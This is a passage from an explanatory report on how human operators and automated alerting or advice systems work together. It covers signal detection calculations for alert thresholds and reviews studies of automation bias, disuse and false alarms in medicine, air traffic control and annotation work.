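| Likelihood ratio the operator should require | 2.45 | 0.25 | 7.8 |
| Cutoff on the operator's scale | 1.35 | −0.16 | 2.12 |
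| Share of real cases acted on | 56% | 95% | 27% |
| Share of harmless cases acted on | 8.9% | 56% | 1.7% |

After an alert, the ideal operator acts even when their own evidence favours "harmless" by a factor of almost four, because misses are very harmful here and the operator is less accurate than the alert system. They therefore act on more than half of the false alarms, which may look like rubber-stamping.

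The ratio between the two standards (about 31 here) depends only on the machine's hit and false alarm rates. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the operator's skill and the costs don't affect it. If the cost of a miss doubled and the machine's threshold did not change, the operator should halve both standards, which would leave their ratio the same.

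### How well the pair can do

Some of the pair's hits follow an alert and some follow silence, so its hit rate is a weighted average. Its false alarm rate works the same way:

pair's hit rate = machine's hit rate × operator's hit rate after an alert + (1 − machine's hit rate) × operator's hit rate after silence

pair's false alarm rate = machine's false alarm rate × operator's false alarm rate after an alert + (1 − machine's false alarm rate) × operator's false alarm rate after silence

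*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology article, gives these formulas for the case where both errors are equally bad. If one error is worse than the other, the difference affects the formulas only through β, as above.

In the worked case, the operator and machine together have a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5.7%. They catch 15.1 of the 20 real cases and raise 56 false alarms, at a cost of 155, which is 33 less than with the machine alone. When reviewing alerts, the operator throws out about 31 of the machine's 72 false alarms but wrongly dismisses 0.7 real cases, for a net saving of 18. When checking the cases the machine didn't flag, the operator finds 1.6 real cases but adds 15 false alarms, for a net saving of nearly 16.

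Meyer and Kuchar wanted a quick way to estimate the most that a pair could achieve. They computed the best joint d′ for many combinations of operator and machine, adjusting both cutoffs each time, and fitted a formula to the results:

best joint d′ ≈ √(operator's d′² + machine's d′² − 0.3 × operator's d′ × machine's d′)

Without the last term, the formula gives the joint d′ of two independent detectors that share their full evidence. The last term approximates what the pair loses because the machine reports only "alert" or "no alert". For the worked case, the formula gives 2.31 and the rates above give 2.26. Some of that difference is fitting error. For a machine with d′ = 2 and an operator with d′ = 1, the formula gives 2.10, while Meyer and Kuchar's own calculation gave 2.06.

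Their main finding is that adding a second detector often helps surprisingly little. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the operator has a d′ of 1 and the machine only 0.5, together they reach at most 1.08. Pairs gain most when the two detectors are about equally good. Still, a small gain in d′ can be worth having. In the worked case, raising it from 2 to 2.26 cuts the total cost by 18%.

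These figures assume that the operator discriminates equally well with or without an alert, which may be wrong. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto which suggested that people discriminate differently after an alert, perhaps because they look more carefully. The figures also leave out the operator's time.

### An operator who shifts too little

People rarely adjust their standards as much as would be ideal under the model, and *Leaving money on the table* is one of several experiments showing this. Suppose the operator makes only half the ideal adjustment, measured on a logarithmic scale. They then require a likelihood ratio of 0.79 after an alert, instead of the ideal 0.25, and 4.4 when there is no alert, instead of 7.8. Together, the operator and the system now catch 14 real cases, with 58 false alarms. The cost rises from 155 to 178, which removes more than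 two thirds of the benefit of adding a person.

Shifting too far is about as harmful. An operator who shifts by twice the ideal amount also ends up at about 178, because they approve nearly every alert and almost never act without one.

Simple rules for combining the two judgments do even worse. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, list several that operators might follow. How well each rule performs is easy to calculate if the operator judges every case as if working alone.

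| How the pair decides | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| Ideal contingent cutoffs | 155 |
| The more accurate detector decides (here, the machine) | 188.5 |
| Act if either one flags the case | 204 |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | 226 |
| Act only if both flag the case | 247 |

In the worked case, acting only when the person and the machine both flag a case would be 59 units worse than letting the machine decide, because the pair misses every case that either one misses. A hospital or bank could easily adopt this rule as a precaution. It would do much better if false alarms were the more serious error.

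Bartlett and McCarley also point out that operators who act more readily after an alert aren't necessarily using contingent cutoffs, though researchers often take this pattern as evidence that they are. Anyone who tends to agree with the machine will produce the same pattern, including someone who tosses a coin. The model is therefore safer as a standard of good performance than as a description of how operators decide.

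### Where should the machine's threshold go?

Now the machine's threshold can move too. Rhim and Goyal (2012), in *Social Teaching*, study a chain of decision makers in which each sees the earlier decisions and only the last one counts. For a chain of two, they derive the best threshold for the first. In the terms used here:

best likelihood-ratio threshold = machine-alone threshold × (operator's false alarm rate after an alert − after silence) / (operator's hit rate after an alert − after silence)

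An alert on a harmless case does damage only if it makes the operator act when they otherwise wouldn't have. The numerator of the fraction measures how often that happens, and the denominator measures how often an alert on a real case makes the operator act when they otherwise wouldn't have.

For the ideal operator above, the fraction is (0.56 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.27), or about 0.8. That lowers the machine's threshold from a likelihood ratio of 2.45 to 1.96. But a lower threshold makes each alert weaker evidence, so the operator has to readjust, which changes the fraction. Repeating the calculation until the values stop changing gives a likelihood ratio of 1.67, or a score of *x* = 1.26, compared with 1.45 under the machine-alone rule. The machine should therefore alert when a case has at least a 3.3% chance of being real, instead of the 4.8% required by the machine-alone rule.

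The direction of this change follows a pattern. Rhim and Goyal show that, with bell-curve evidence, the first decision maker should be "open-minded" and treat the unlikely possibility as less unlikely than it is. At *x* = 1.26 the machine behaves as though 2.9% of cases were real, when the true figure is 2%. A machine that rarely alerts is almost always silent, so its silence tells the operator little. A more even split between alerts and silence passes on more of what the machine knows. When the machine-alone rule is so lenient that it flags almost everything, the same logic says to raise the threshold. (The proof relies on an inequality that Rhim and Goyal checked by plotting it, and it assumes two equally good detectors, so the worked case agrees with the result without strictly falling under it.)

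But all this tuning lowers the ideal pair's cost only from 155 to 153, and it raises the number of alerts per 1,000 cases from 87 to 117. If each alert took even a little of the operator's time, the change might not be worth making. The table compares several thresholds for several kinds of operator, who all know how the machine is set and adjust to it as described.

| Machine's threshold | Alerts per 1,000 | Operator shifts ideally | Shifts half as far | Judges only flagged cases | Follows every alert |
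| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x* = 1.45 (machine-alone rule) | 87 | 155 | 178 | 171 | 188.5 |
| *x* = 1.26 (best for the ideal pair) | 117 | 153 | 177 | 163 | 194 |
| *x* = 1.00 (Youden's index) | 172 | 156 | 179 | 161 | 219 |
| *x* = 0.36 (hit rate of 95%) | 373 | 186 | 199 | 186 | 374 |

For an operator who weighs the alert against their own evidence, any threshold between 1 and 1.45 gives almost the same result. Getting that operator to shift fully instead of halfway saves about 23, more than ten times what fine-tuning the threshold saves. Someone running this system should focus on teaching operators how much weight to give an alert.

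The flat region does not extend to the 95% setting, which is worse for everyone in the table. An ideal operator still halves the cost there, from 374 to 186, but only if they know about the setting. If someone lowered the threshold from 1.45 to 0.36 without telling the operator, and the operator kept their old standards, the cost would be 243, because each alert would be much weaker evidence than the operator believed.

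Sorkin and Woods found that choosing the machine's settings with the operator's workload in mind could bring large gains. Their finding is compatible with the difference of only 2 units found here, because the worked case assumes an ideal operator who examines all 1,000 cases with equal care, however many alerts arrive. Few people could do that. A threshold can matter far more if it changes how much attention operators give to each case, or whether they respond at all.

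*An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) tested two warning thresholds with ten drivers, who were paid to make safe decisions about when to pass in a simulator. A warning sounded when the probability that the gap was inadequate exceeded the threshold. The threshold that was best for the machine alone missed no dangerous gaps but gave frequent false alarms. Drivers did best with the threshold calculated for driver and machine together, which missed some dangerous gaps but gave no false alarms. The machine-alone threshold was still better than no warnings, but four drivers sometimes ignored its warnings and tried risky passes, possibly because of earlier false alarms. Ten drivers in a simulator are limited evidence, but the result at least shows that the best threshold for the pair can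 be stricter than the machine's as well as more lenient.

### Approving everything, or ignoring everything

An operator who acts on every alert and never acts without one adds nothing. In Rhim and Goyal's formula, the fraction becomes (1 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 1, so the rule is the same as for the machine alone, and the lowest possible cost is 188.5. The choice of threshold matters most with this operator. Lowering it to 1.26, to suit an ideal operator, would raise the cost to 194, and lowering it to 0.36 would double the cost. An organisation that sets a lenient threshold because "a human checks every alert" is relying on the human to reject some of them.

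If the operator ignores all alerts, the fraction is zero divided by zero. Every threshold has the same cost, 263, because nothing the machine does affects the outcome. Retuning the machine won't help until someone finds out why the operator ignores it.

Many real operators instead check flagged cases carefully but never see the rest, like a fraud analyst with a queue of suspicious payments. They can reject false alarms but can't recover misses, so the machine should flag cases more readily. The best threshold for this operator is about *x* = 1.07, which gives a cost of 161, 10 less than the machine-alone setting. The saving is worthwhile, but it requires about 156 alerts per 1,000 cases, nearly twice as many as before.

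### When both look at the same evidence

The operator's evidence is often not independent of the machine's, although we have assumed so far that it is. The reviewer who approved the Kenwood alert was looking at the same image that the software had misclassified, and a bag that software mistakes for a gun may well look like a gun to a person too.

Suppose the operator in the worked case sees nothing that the machine hasn't already used, so that their impression is a noisier reading of the machine's score. (In this case, the operator's evidence and the machine's have a correlation of 0.75 within each group of cases.) The best the operator can do is follow an alert set by the cost rule, at a cost of 188.5, and the whole saving of 33 from adding a person disappears. If they wrongly treat their evidence as independent and use the cutoffs calculated earlier, the cost is about 191, slightly more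 than if they had ignored their own evidence and followed the alert.

Overlap does more harm when the machine is the weaker detector. If the machine instead has a d′ of 1 and works from part of what the operator already sees, an ideal operator would ignore it, and the cost would stay at 263. But an operator who treats each alert as new evidence counts the same clue twice, which raises the cost to 281.5. The operator would do better alone, even though the machine performs better than chance and the operator's response to it seems reasonable.

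*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of this problem, in which the effect of an AI system is the value of what it adds to the operator's knowledge, minus a penalty for the operator's mistakes in using it. The system does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. The paper studies a mistake called *correlation neglect*, which is treating the system's output as independent of what the operator already knows when both draw on the same evidence. For example, a doctor might count a test result twice by adding it to a recommendation that already took it into account.

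In their model, the best arrangement as the machine improves depends on the overlap. When overlap is low, even an operator who ignores the overlap benefits from the machine's help. When overlap is intermediate, a weak machine makes the operator worse, and it is better to withhold its output until the machine is accurate enough to outweigh the harm from double counting. When overlap is high, the operator should decide without the machine's help until the machine is good enough to decide alone. In all three cases, a strong enough machine does better without the operator, but only because the model assumes that people never learn to use the machine better.

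Some experimental evidence supports the basic effect. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people monitor a system for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm while also doing a tracking task. The alarm's information was independent of the person's, partly independent or dependent. The more dependent it was, the worse the person and alarm performed together. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially with more dependent information, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably closer to real life.

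This affects which system to buy as well as where to set its threshold. Amin and colleagues show that a system's value to an operator can be far smaller or far larger than its value on its own. In one of their examples, a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's observations nor the system's analysis alone could justify treatment, but the two together might if they draw on different evidence. A hospital that compares two systems by their standalone accuracy could therefore pick the wrong one if the more accurate system mostly detects what its doctors can already see.

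## How well do people use alerts and recommendations?

Operators can give a system's output too little weight (disuse) or repeat its mistakes (automation bias). Laboratory psychologists mostly report disuse, while trials with doctors mostly report automation bias. This disagreement is partly real and partly due to how the two groups of researchers count mistakes.

### Good advice, half used

In three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 people to judge whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. The task was hard because the dominant colour filled only about 52% of the image. On half of the main trials, participants first saw the answer of an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew that figure, had practised with the aid for 50 trials, and found out after every answer whether they had been right, so they were well placed to learn how much to trust it.

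Participants were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% with the aid. They would have been right more often if they had ignored the images and copied the aid every time.

Bartlett and McCarley also calculated the d′ that participants would have reached under seven rules for combining their own judgment with the aid's. The table gives the average difference across the three experiments.

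| Rule | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
| --- | --- |
| Average both strengths of evidence, with more weight on the better detector | 1.00 |
| Average both strengths of evidence equally | 0.92 |
| Ideal contingent cutoffs | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either one does | 0.46 |
| The more accurate detector decides | 0.29 |
| Side with the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | −0.27 |

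The aid raised d′ by 0.54 on average. Ideal contingent cutoffs would have raised it by 1.23, so participants got less than half of the benefit available from a plain yes-or-no verdict. Awarding points for correct answers and deducting them for wrong ones made no clear difference in the third experiment.

A more realistic task produced worse results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with a 93% reliable aid. Their performance came closest to that of the coin-toss rule, the least efficient rule the researchers considered. This remained true when the researchers changed the timing of the aid's output or how common the knives were.

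People waste more of the benefit from a better aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's discrimination and the worst one did not. Yet people came close to ideal performance with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid. *Leaving money on the table* found the same pattern in a study of 127 participants that also varied the task's difficulty. Performance was furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

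### Why people waste more of a better aid

The most likely explanation is that people shift their standards of evidence in the right direction but not far enough. In the colour experiments, the ideal cutoff was 1.19 standard deviations to one side of neutral or the other, depending on the aid's verdict. Participants' average cutoffs were 0.54 on one side and 0.60 on the other, about half the ideal shift. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta", after β, the symbol for the required likelihood ratio. It also appears when experimenters change the base rate or the payoffs instead of supplying an aid.

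Shifting too little in response to an aid does little harm when the aid is poor. If both colours are equally common, a verdict of "orange" from a 60% reliable aid makes the odds of orange 1.5 to 1, so an operator who barely shifts is nearly right. With a 96% reliable aid, the odds are 24 to 1, and an operator who barely shifts wastes most of the aid's information. Harder tasks also call for larger shifts, because an operator with half the d′ should shift twice as far.

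Shifting the cutoff too little may not fully explain the participants' results. By a rough calculation, a person with typical unaided skill who used those average cutoffs on every trial would be right about 92% of the time, slightly more often than the participants were. Differences between people could explain the gap, but so could a habit of sometimes deferring to the aid. Bartlett and McCarley found that a second model fitted their data almost as well. In that model, people who disagree with the aid give in on a random share of trials, however sure they are of their own view. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested both models in two further experiments. The best fit was a mixture, in which people sometimes shift their cutoff too little and sometimes defer.

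Sluggish operators and operators who defer at random need different training. A sluggish operator still overrides the machine mainly when their own evidence is strong, but needs to learn how much stronger that evidence should be before they override. An operator who defers at random overrides the machine at the wrong times, so telling them to trust it more would not fix the problem.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

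The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

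The system made ten correct suggestions and then erred 30% of the time, which would lead anyone who learns from experience to trust it too much. The review rightly warns against applying these figures directly to practice, but the study does show that expertise only partly protects people from being misled.

Errors in a language model's recommendations can also worsen doctors' judgments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician's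 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

However, the trial had no group without AI, so we cannot tell how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. Some of the gap must come from losing three good recommendations.

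A follow-up with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again put errors in half of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the opinions of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The researchers present this as a way to preserve clinical judgment, but the improvement may not be due only to better judgment, because the traffic light also gave doctors new information about which recommendations were wrong.

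Asking doctors for an answer before they see the advice shows which answers the advice changed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians and a language-model assistant that cites medical sources. The physicians answered 70.8% of dermatology questions correctly alone and 82.6% after seeing the assistant's answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

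Physicians more often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the assistant's wrong one, even though citations are meant to help people check answers. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because the answer had already persuaded them.

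Doctors can also improve on bad advice without rejecting it outright. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases in which an AI system often recommended poor treatment. Physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen a treatment that experts rated optimal 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, although the difference between these two groups could be chance. Physicians moved towards the recommended treatment about as much when it was bad as when it was good. But when it was bad, they often settled on a similar plan, such as one with a slightly different dose of fluids, and similar plans were far more likely to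 be optimal than less similar ones. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

Disuse also occurs in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, and used a correct suggestion to fix their own mistake in only 8%.

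### Some wrong advice is worth following

The measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists used AI support to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The advice also led them to correct 29 mistakes, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good. The 7% understates how often they followed wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include every case in which the advice was right and this error could not happen. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a correct answer in the face of wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%, but that is 35% of the 48 decisions where they were right and the assistant was wrong.

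A more basic problem with counting only the cases where advice was wrong is that the operator does not know which cases those are. Even the ideal operator in the worked case acts on more than half of the machine's false alarms, because it is sometimes better to follow a good but fallible machine than one's own impression.

The colour experiments show how misleading it can be to count only the errors people go along with. The average cutoffs and a typical unaided d′ of 2 imply that an ideal user of the 93% reliable aid would go along with nearly 60% of its errors and reject about 1% of its correct verdicts. The actual participants went along with about a third of its errors and rejected about 6% of its correct verdicts. They would look good in a study of automation bias, but they were less accurate than the ideal user because correct verdicts were so much more common than errors.

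Finding that people followed wrong advice does not by itself show that they trusted the system too much. The Dratsch result is strong evidence of a problem because the drop in accuracy was very large and the system was wrong in 30% of the later cases. A small drop with a highly accurate system might occur even when people use it properly.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who has studied warnings for decades, distinguishes *compliance*, acting when an alert comes, from *reliance*, not acting when none comes. An operator might be good at one and bad at the other. The Tempe driver relied far too much on the absence of alerts, but she had responded promptly to the alert she received earlier in the trip.

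In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are right, and reliance on how often cases without an alert are harmless. In the worked case, only 16% of alerts are right, but 99.4% of the cases without an alert are harmless, so an operator could reasonably double-check the alerts and leave the rest alone. False alarms should therefore mainly reduce compliance, since they give operators reason to doubt the alerts. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because operators learn that cases without an alert aren't always safe and begin to check for themselves.

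Experiments broadly support the distinction between compliance and reliance but, contrary to this account, false alarms also affect reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, who raised the question in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), found in experiments that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied the accuracy of alerts and of silence separately. They found that the accuracy of alerts affected reliance, but the accuracy of silence hardly affected compliance.

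One plausible reason is that false alarms are much easier to notice than misses. A false alarm interrupts people, who then discover that nothing is wrong, whereas they may discover a miss much later or never. Someone who has seen a system repeatedly make obvious mistakes may doubt everything about it, including its silence. That would be an error if the system raises many false alarms because of a low threshold, which makes its silence more trustworthy.

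### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

In the *cry-wolf effect*, people ignore true alerts, or respond to them late, because of earlier false ones. It is sensible to comply somewhat less with alerts that are usually wrong, since they are weaker evidence, but harm comes when people assume such alerts are safe to ignore.

Bartlett and McCarley note from earlier experiments that people who cannot check alerts for themselves often act on a share of them roughly equal to the share that are correct. If 16% of alerts are correct, they act on about 16% of all alerts. In the worked case, an operator who did this would lose most of the machine's benefit, even though the response feels proportionate. Picking those alerts at random would catch 2.3 of the 20 real cases, at a total cost of about 365, compared with 188.5 for acting on every alert and 400 for switching the machine off.

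Field evidence from air traffic control is more reassuring. Controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records to examine 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true alerts, which suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to disregard them. Nor did those facilities have more cases of aircraft coming too close together. Controllers had often begun to move the aircraft before the alert sounded.

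That last detail probably explains the result. A controller watching the radar can judge the conflict independently and uses the alert as a backup, so false alerts have little chance to change what the controller does. For the same reason, it is hard to tell what a lack of response means. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief, and a controller who has already dealt with a problem has no reason to respond again.

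The study is limited because five facilities are few for comparing false alarm rates, and 47% is low by the standards of many alerting systems. More recently, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) reported in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* that experts had classified 313 conflict alerts, nearly all of those they reviewed, as false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said that false alerts increased their workload and 38% said the alerts made them less aware of the traffic. The survey didn't measure failures to respond, but these complaints show that false alarms can do harm even if everyone keeps answering them.

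The journal version of the radar study, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), accepts that researchers have established the cry-wolf effect in health care and in systems monitoring. Controllers can check an alert against their radar screen, but a nurse in another room or a teacher behind a classroom door has no such display. The effect seems most likely where the alert is the operator's only source of information and checking it means leaving other work.

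### Same accuracy, different errors

A recommendation can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with word puzzles. Each of 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading ones. One group had no help. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group got the evidence and the tools but no recommendation.

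The groups differed significantly in how much evidence people required before saying yes, but not in accuracy or d′. Without help, this cutoff was 1.16 on the usual scale, where zero is neutral and positive numbers mean reluctance to say yes. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. The group without recommendations stayed close to the unaided level but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the group with a bare recommendation. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their cutoffs were no more stable.

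Benk and Miller give the example of a forensic analyst who matches suspects to digital files. If a recommendation makes the analyst more willing to declare a match, more innocent people are accused, and a test that measures only accuracy may not reveal this.

"Bias" may be too strong a word for the shift, though. Participants without help were extremely reluctant to say yes, and those with recommendations were less reluctant, but still reluctant. Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong yes is compared with a wrong no. The reported cutoffs also combine answers given after a recommendation of yes with answers given after a recommendation of no, so they do not show whether people responded sensibly to each recommendation or just became more willing to say yes.

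### When to expect each fault

Disuse is the more likely fault when the system is clearly more accurate than the operator and the operator can form their own opinion at a glance. The colour experiments met both conditions and also showed participants every mistake the aid made. Expertise also seems to make disuse more likely. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but in the endoscopy study experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

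Automation bias is more likely when checking the advice takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong outputs. Under time pressure, the pathologists gave in to wrong advice about as often as they did without it, but made worse estimates when they gave in.

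Advice is especially persuasive when it appears to have independent support. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. The system was right 75% of the time, whether or not its assessments from the two sources agreed. People still followed its advice more when they were shown that the assessments agreed, but showing them a disagreement had no effect on how much they followed it.

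Automation bias is also a danger when a system is less accurate on the case at hand than it is on average. Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis system did better than the original doctors across 6,928 past patients, but its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. A doctor who trusted it based on its overall record would trust it too much in those cases, where doctors most want a second opinion.

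The same people can reject good advice and accept bad advice. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when physicians were wrong and the AI assistant was right, they failed to take its advice 36% of the time. When they were right and it was wrong, they gave up their own answer 35% of the time. Telling them to trust the assistant more would have reduced the first figure and probably raised the second. To lower both, they would need a better way to tell when the assistant was right.

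## Should an alerting system be set to miss less or to raise fewer false alarms?

An organisation that has bought a detector usually can't make it more accurate, but it can set the threshold to choose which errors its operators will have to deal with. As a rule of thumb, a lower threshold makes sense when operators can dismiss false alarms at a glance, and a higher one when ruling them out is slow, dangerous or hard.

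The worked case shows how much this could matter. A false alarm did one unit of harm in that case because the machine acted on it. If an operator instead checks every alert, always recognises a false alarm and never dismisses a real case, the only harm from a false alarm is the trouble of checking it. If that is about a ninth of a unit, the best setting is the one with a 95% hit rate, which was a terrible choice for the machine alone. The total harm at that setting is 60, compared with 124 at the machine-alone threshold. But if each false alarm does three units of harm, perhaps because checking it means an invasive test, the threshold should rise to *x* = 2.0. The machine then raises only 22 false alarms but misses half of the real cases.

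Real operators are less reliable than that, and a false alarm can affect them beyond the time they spend checking it. Several experiments have compared people doing the same task with differently set systems, and the rule explains some of the results much better than others.

### When a false alarm takes two clicks to remove

The best evidence for a low threshold comes from video anonymisation, in which workers draw a box around every face so that software can blur it. A face missed in one frame can identify the person throughout the video. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) reports an experiment with 78 professional annotators, divided into three groups of 26. One group drew the boxes by hand. The second corrected boxes from a "restrained" AI, which used only detections with a confidence of at least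 0.8, and the third corrected boxes from a "zealous" AI, which accepted detections with a confidence as low as 0.01. All three groups worked on the same 24 clips, each 30 seconds long.

A clip took 63 minutes on average by hand, 55 minutes with the restrained AI and 44 minutes with the zealous one. The zealous group also found a significantly larger share of the faces than the restrained group. The time savings came from clips with two or more faces to follow at once, and the three methods took similar amounts of time when there was only about one.

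The researchers had predicted this result from watching annotators work. Deleting a false detection takes two clicks, however many frames it spans. Adding a missed face means drawing a box and then adjusting it over many frames, so the work grows with the number of frames in which the face was missed.

However, the two systems differed in more than their thresholds. The restrained AI followed faces from frame to frame with a standard tracker meant for fully automatic use, while the zealous AI used one the researchers had designed for annotators. In pilot studies, annotators had spent most of their effort on a small fraction of the AI's suggestions, such as clusters of duplicate boxes and faces that appeared for only a few frames. The new tracker merged the duplicates and deleted anything that lasted fewer than ten frames, including some real faces. The study therefore suggests that designers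 can use a lower threshold if they first remove the false alarms that take longest to fix, but it doesn't show that a threshold of 0.01 would have worked by itself.

The restrained AI may also have left its users with worse habits. When all three groups then annotated 12 more clips by hand, the group that had used the restrained AI was slower than the other two, mainly because of its less experienced members. It also found fewer faces than the group that had used the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that people had come to see the restrained AI's incomplete work as good enough. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the difference in trackers could also explain the results.

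False alarms are easier to correct than misses in a much simpler task too. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked people to decide whether an image of ten letter-like shapes contained a perfect T. A simulated AI drew a box around any shape it identified as a perfect T. In one experiment, which analysed results from 587 people, some groups saw an AI whose only errors were false alarms and others saw one whose only errors were misses. People corrected the false alarms significantly more often. They had to look at only one shape to check a box, but had to search all ten when there was no box.

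In another of their experiments, people whose AI had missed a T were less likely to find it than people who had no AI. A high threshold can therefore make the AI miss more cases and also make people less likely to find the ones it misses. But operators can dismiss a false alarm only if they check it, and even the easy ones got past some participants. People accepted more of them from an AI that was right 95% of the time than from one that was right 50% of the time, presumably because they had stopped looking inside the boxes.

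Giving people a second task can reverse the advantage. Matzen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which people did a tracking task while an automatic aid helped them monitor a system. They did worse with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. People watched the raw data themselves when the aid often missed things, but when it often raised false alarms they had to evaluate each alert, which slowed them down and led to more errors even when the alerts were right. Even a one-second check can hurt performance if the operator needs that second for something else. This may also help explain why drivers in the passing simulator did better with the stricter warning, since someone about to pull out has little time to check whether an alarm is false.

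### What false alarms do to the rest of the search

False alarms can make people more likely to miss problems that the system didn't flag, even when they are free to disregard the alarms. *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) describes a test of computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. One radiologist read 120 mammograms with 95 known abnormalities, ignoring whatever the software had marked and reporting only suspicious areas elsewhere. With no marks on the images, the radiologist found 76% of the abnormalities. With marks, the radiologist found only 43% to 60% of the abnormalities that the software had left unmarked. Detection in the unmarked areas got worse when the number of false marks rose from 0.5 to 2 per image.

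One reader following an unusual instruction is weak evidence, but Gadala and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Zheng and colleagues that found the same pattern. In that study, more false marks led readers to miss more possible cancers in unmarked areas, and readers sometimes did better without the computer. The software in these studies is long out of date, but the probable mechanism doesn't depend on its quality. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, which reports more recent experiments, suggests that people search a marked area first and then the rest of the image less thoroughly.

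This is a serious problem for the rule of thumb. A radiologist might dismiss each false mark in a second and still miss a cancer because of the marks. The risk was lower for the face annotators because their job required them to check every frame, and perhaps also because the AI set to miss fewer faces left so few for them to find.

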